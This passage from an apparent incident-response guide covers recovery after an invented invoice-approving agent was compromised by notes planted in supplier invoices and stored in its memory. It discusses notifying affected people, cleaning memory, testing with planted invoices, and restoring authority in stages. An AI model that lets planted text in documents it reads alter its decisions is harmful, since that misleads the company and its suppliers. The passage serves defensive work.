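Under breach law, companies notify the people whose data was exposed. After a compromised decision, the company should first notify those whose outcome changed, such as customers who were refused a refund, and then anyone who relied on the result. For the invented invoice agent, the inventory lists the people who relied on the result as the treasury clerk, purchasing staff and the external auditor. The supplier needs to know why the company is asking for money back. Suppliers whose invoices the note never reached don't need a warning, unless the logs are too poor to rule them out.

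Organisations should notify the people with the most to lose first. In Massachusetts, a task force began with about 10,000 people, including those in custody, awaiting trial, or on probation or parole.

The prosecutors' 2016 letters also show how notice can fail. The envelope named a claims company in Philadelphia as the sender, and the court thought recipients might discard it as junk mail. The letter didn't mention the right to a lawyer, and its Spanish translation was barely intelligible. The court wanted the next notice to include a telephone number, a box to tick and a stamped envelope. Officials also set out to correct the criminal records of people whose cases had been dismissed.

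A company should likewise state which decision the agent influenced, what it has already corrected, and how to challenge the result. If it knows it owes money, it should pay without waiting for a claim. It also has to correct copies of the decision held elsewhere, such as in a customer's refund history.

### When an agent may have its authority back

The owner of the grant should decide whether to restore an agent's authority, but first needs to know how the compromise happened and whether the company has closed the entry point. If the hypothetical agent still stores suppliers' claims as facts, another invoice can cause it to store the same note again.

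The agent's memory must also be clean. *ElephantAgent* (2026) describes ten trials in which a second model identified where hostile text had entered. The system then restored the last clean checkpoint every time, in a median of 1.8 seconds, and made the corrupted state unusable. But all ten trials used the same kind of attack. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a study of five memory systems, none of which reliably stopped using withdrawn records. The company should therefore both inspect the stored records and test the agent's behaviour.

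The tests should include the nine altered decisions, new invoices with similar planted notes, and ordinary work. If an agent makes no errors in n independent tests, its true error rate is, with 95% confidence, below roughly

3 ÷ n

Three hundred correct decisions would suggest an error rate below 1% on invoices of that kind. At 50 invoices a day, a clerk could check that many in six working days, during which the agent would only recommend approvals. Results on ordinary invoices are little evidence of how the agent handles an attack, so the planted invoices need to be counted separately.

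The owner can then restore the agent's authority in stages, perhaps starting with the original limit of €2,000 per invoice, and record each change in the inventory. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure and identifying irreversible effects before enabling a change to an agent. The invented company could rehearse withdrawing a day's approvals before 4 p.m., and have a person handle payments to new bank accounts until the agent has passed the tests with planted notes.
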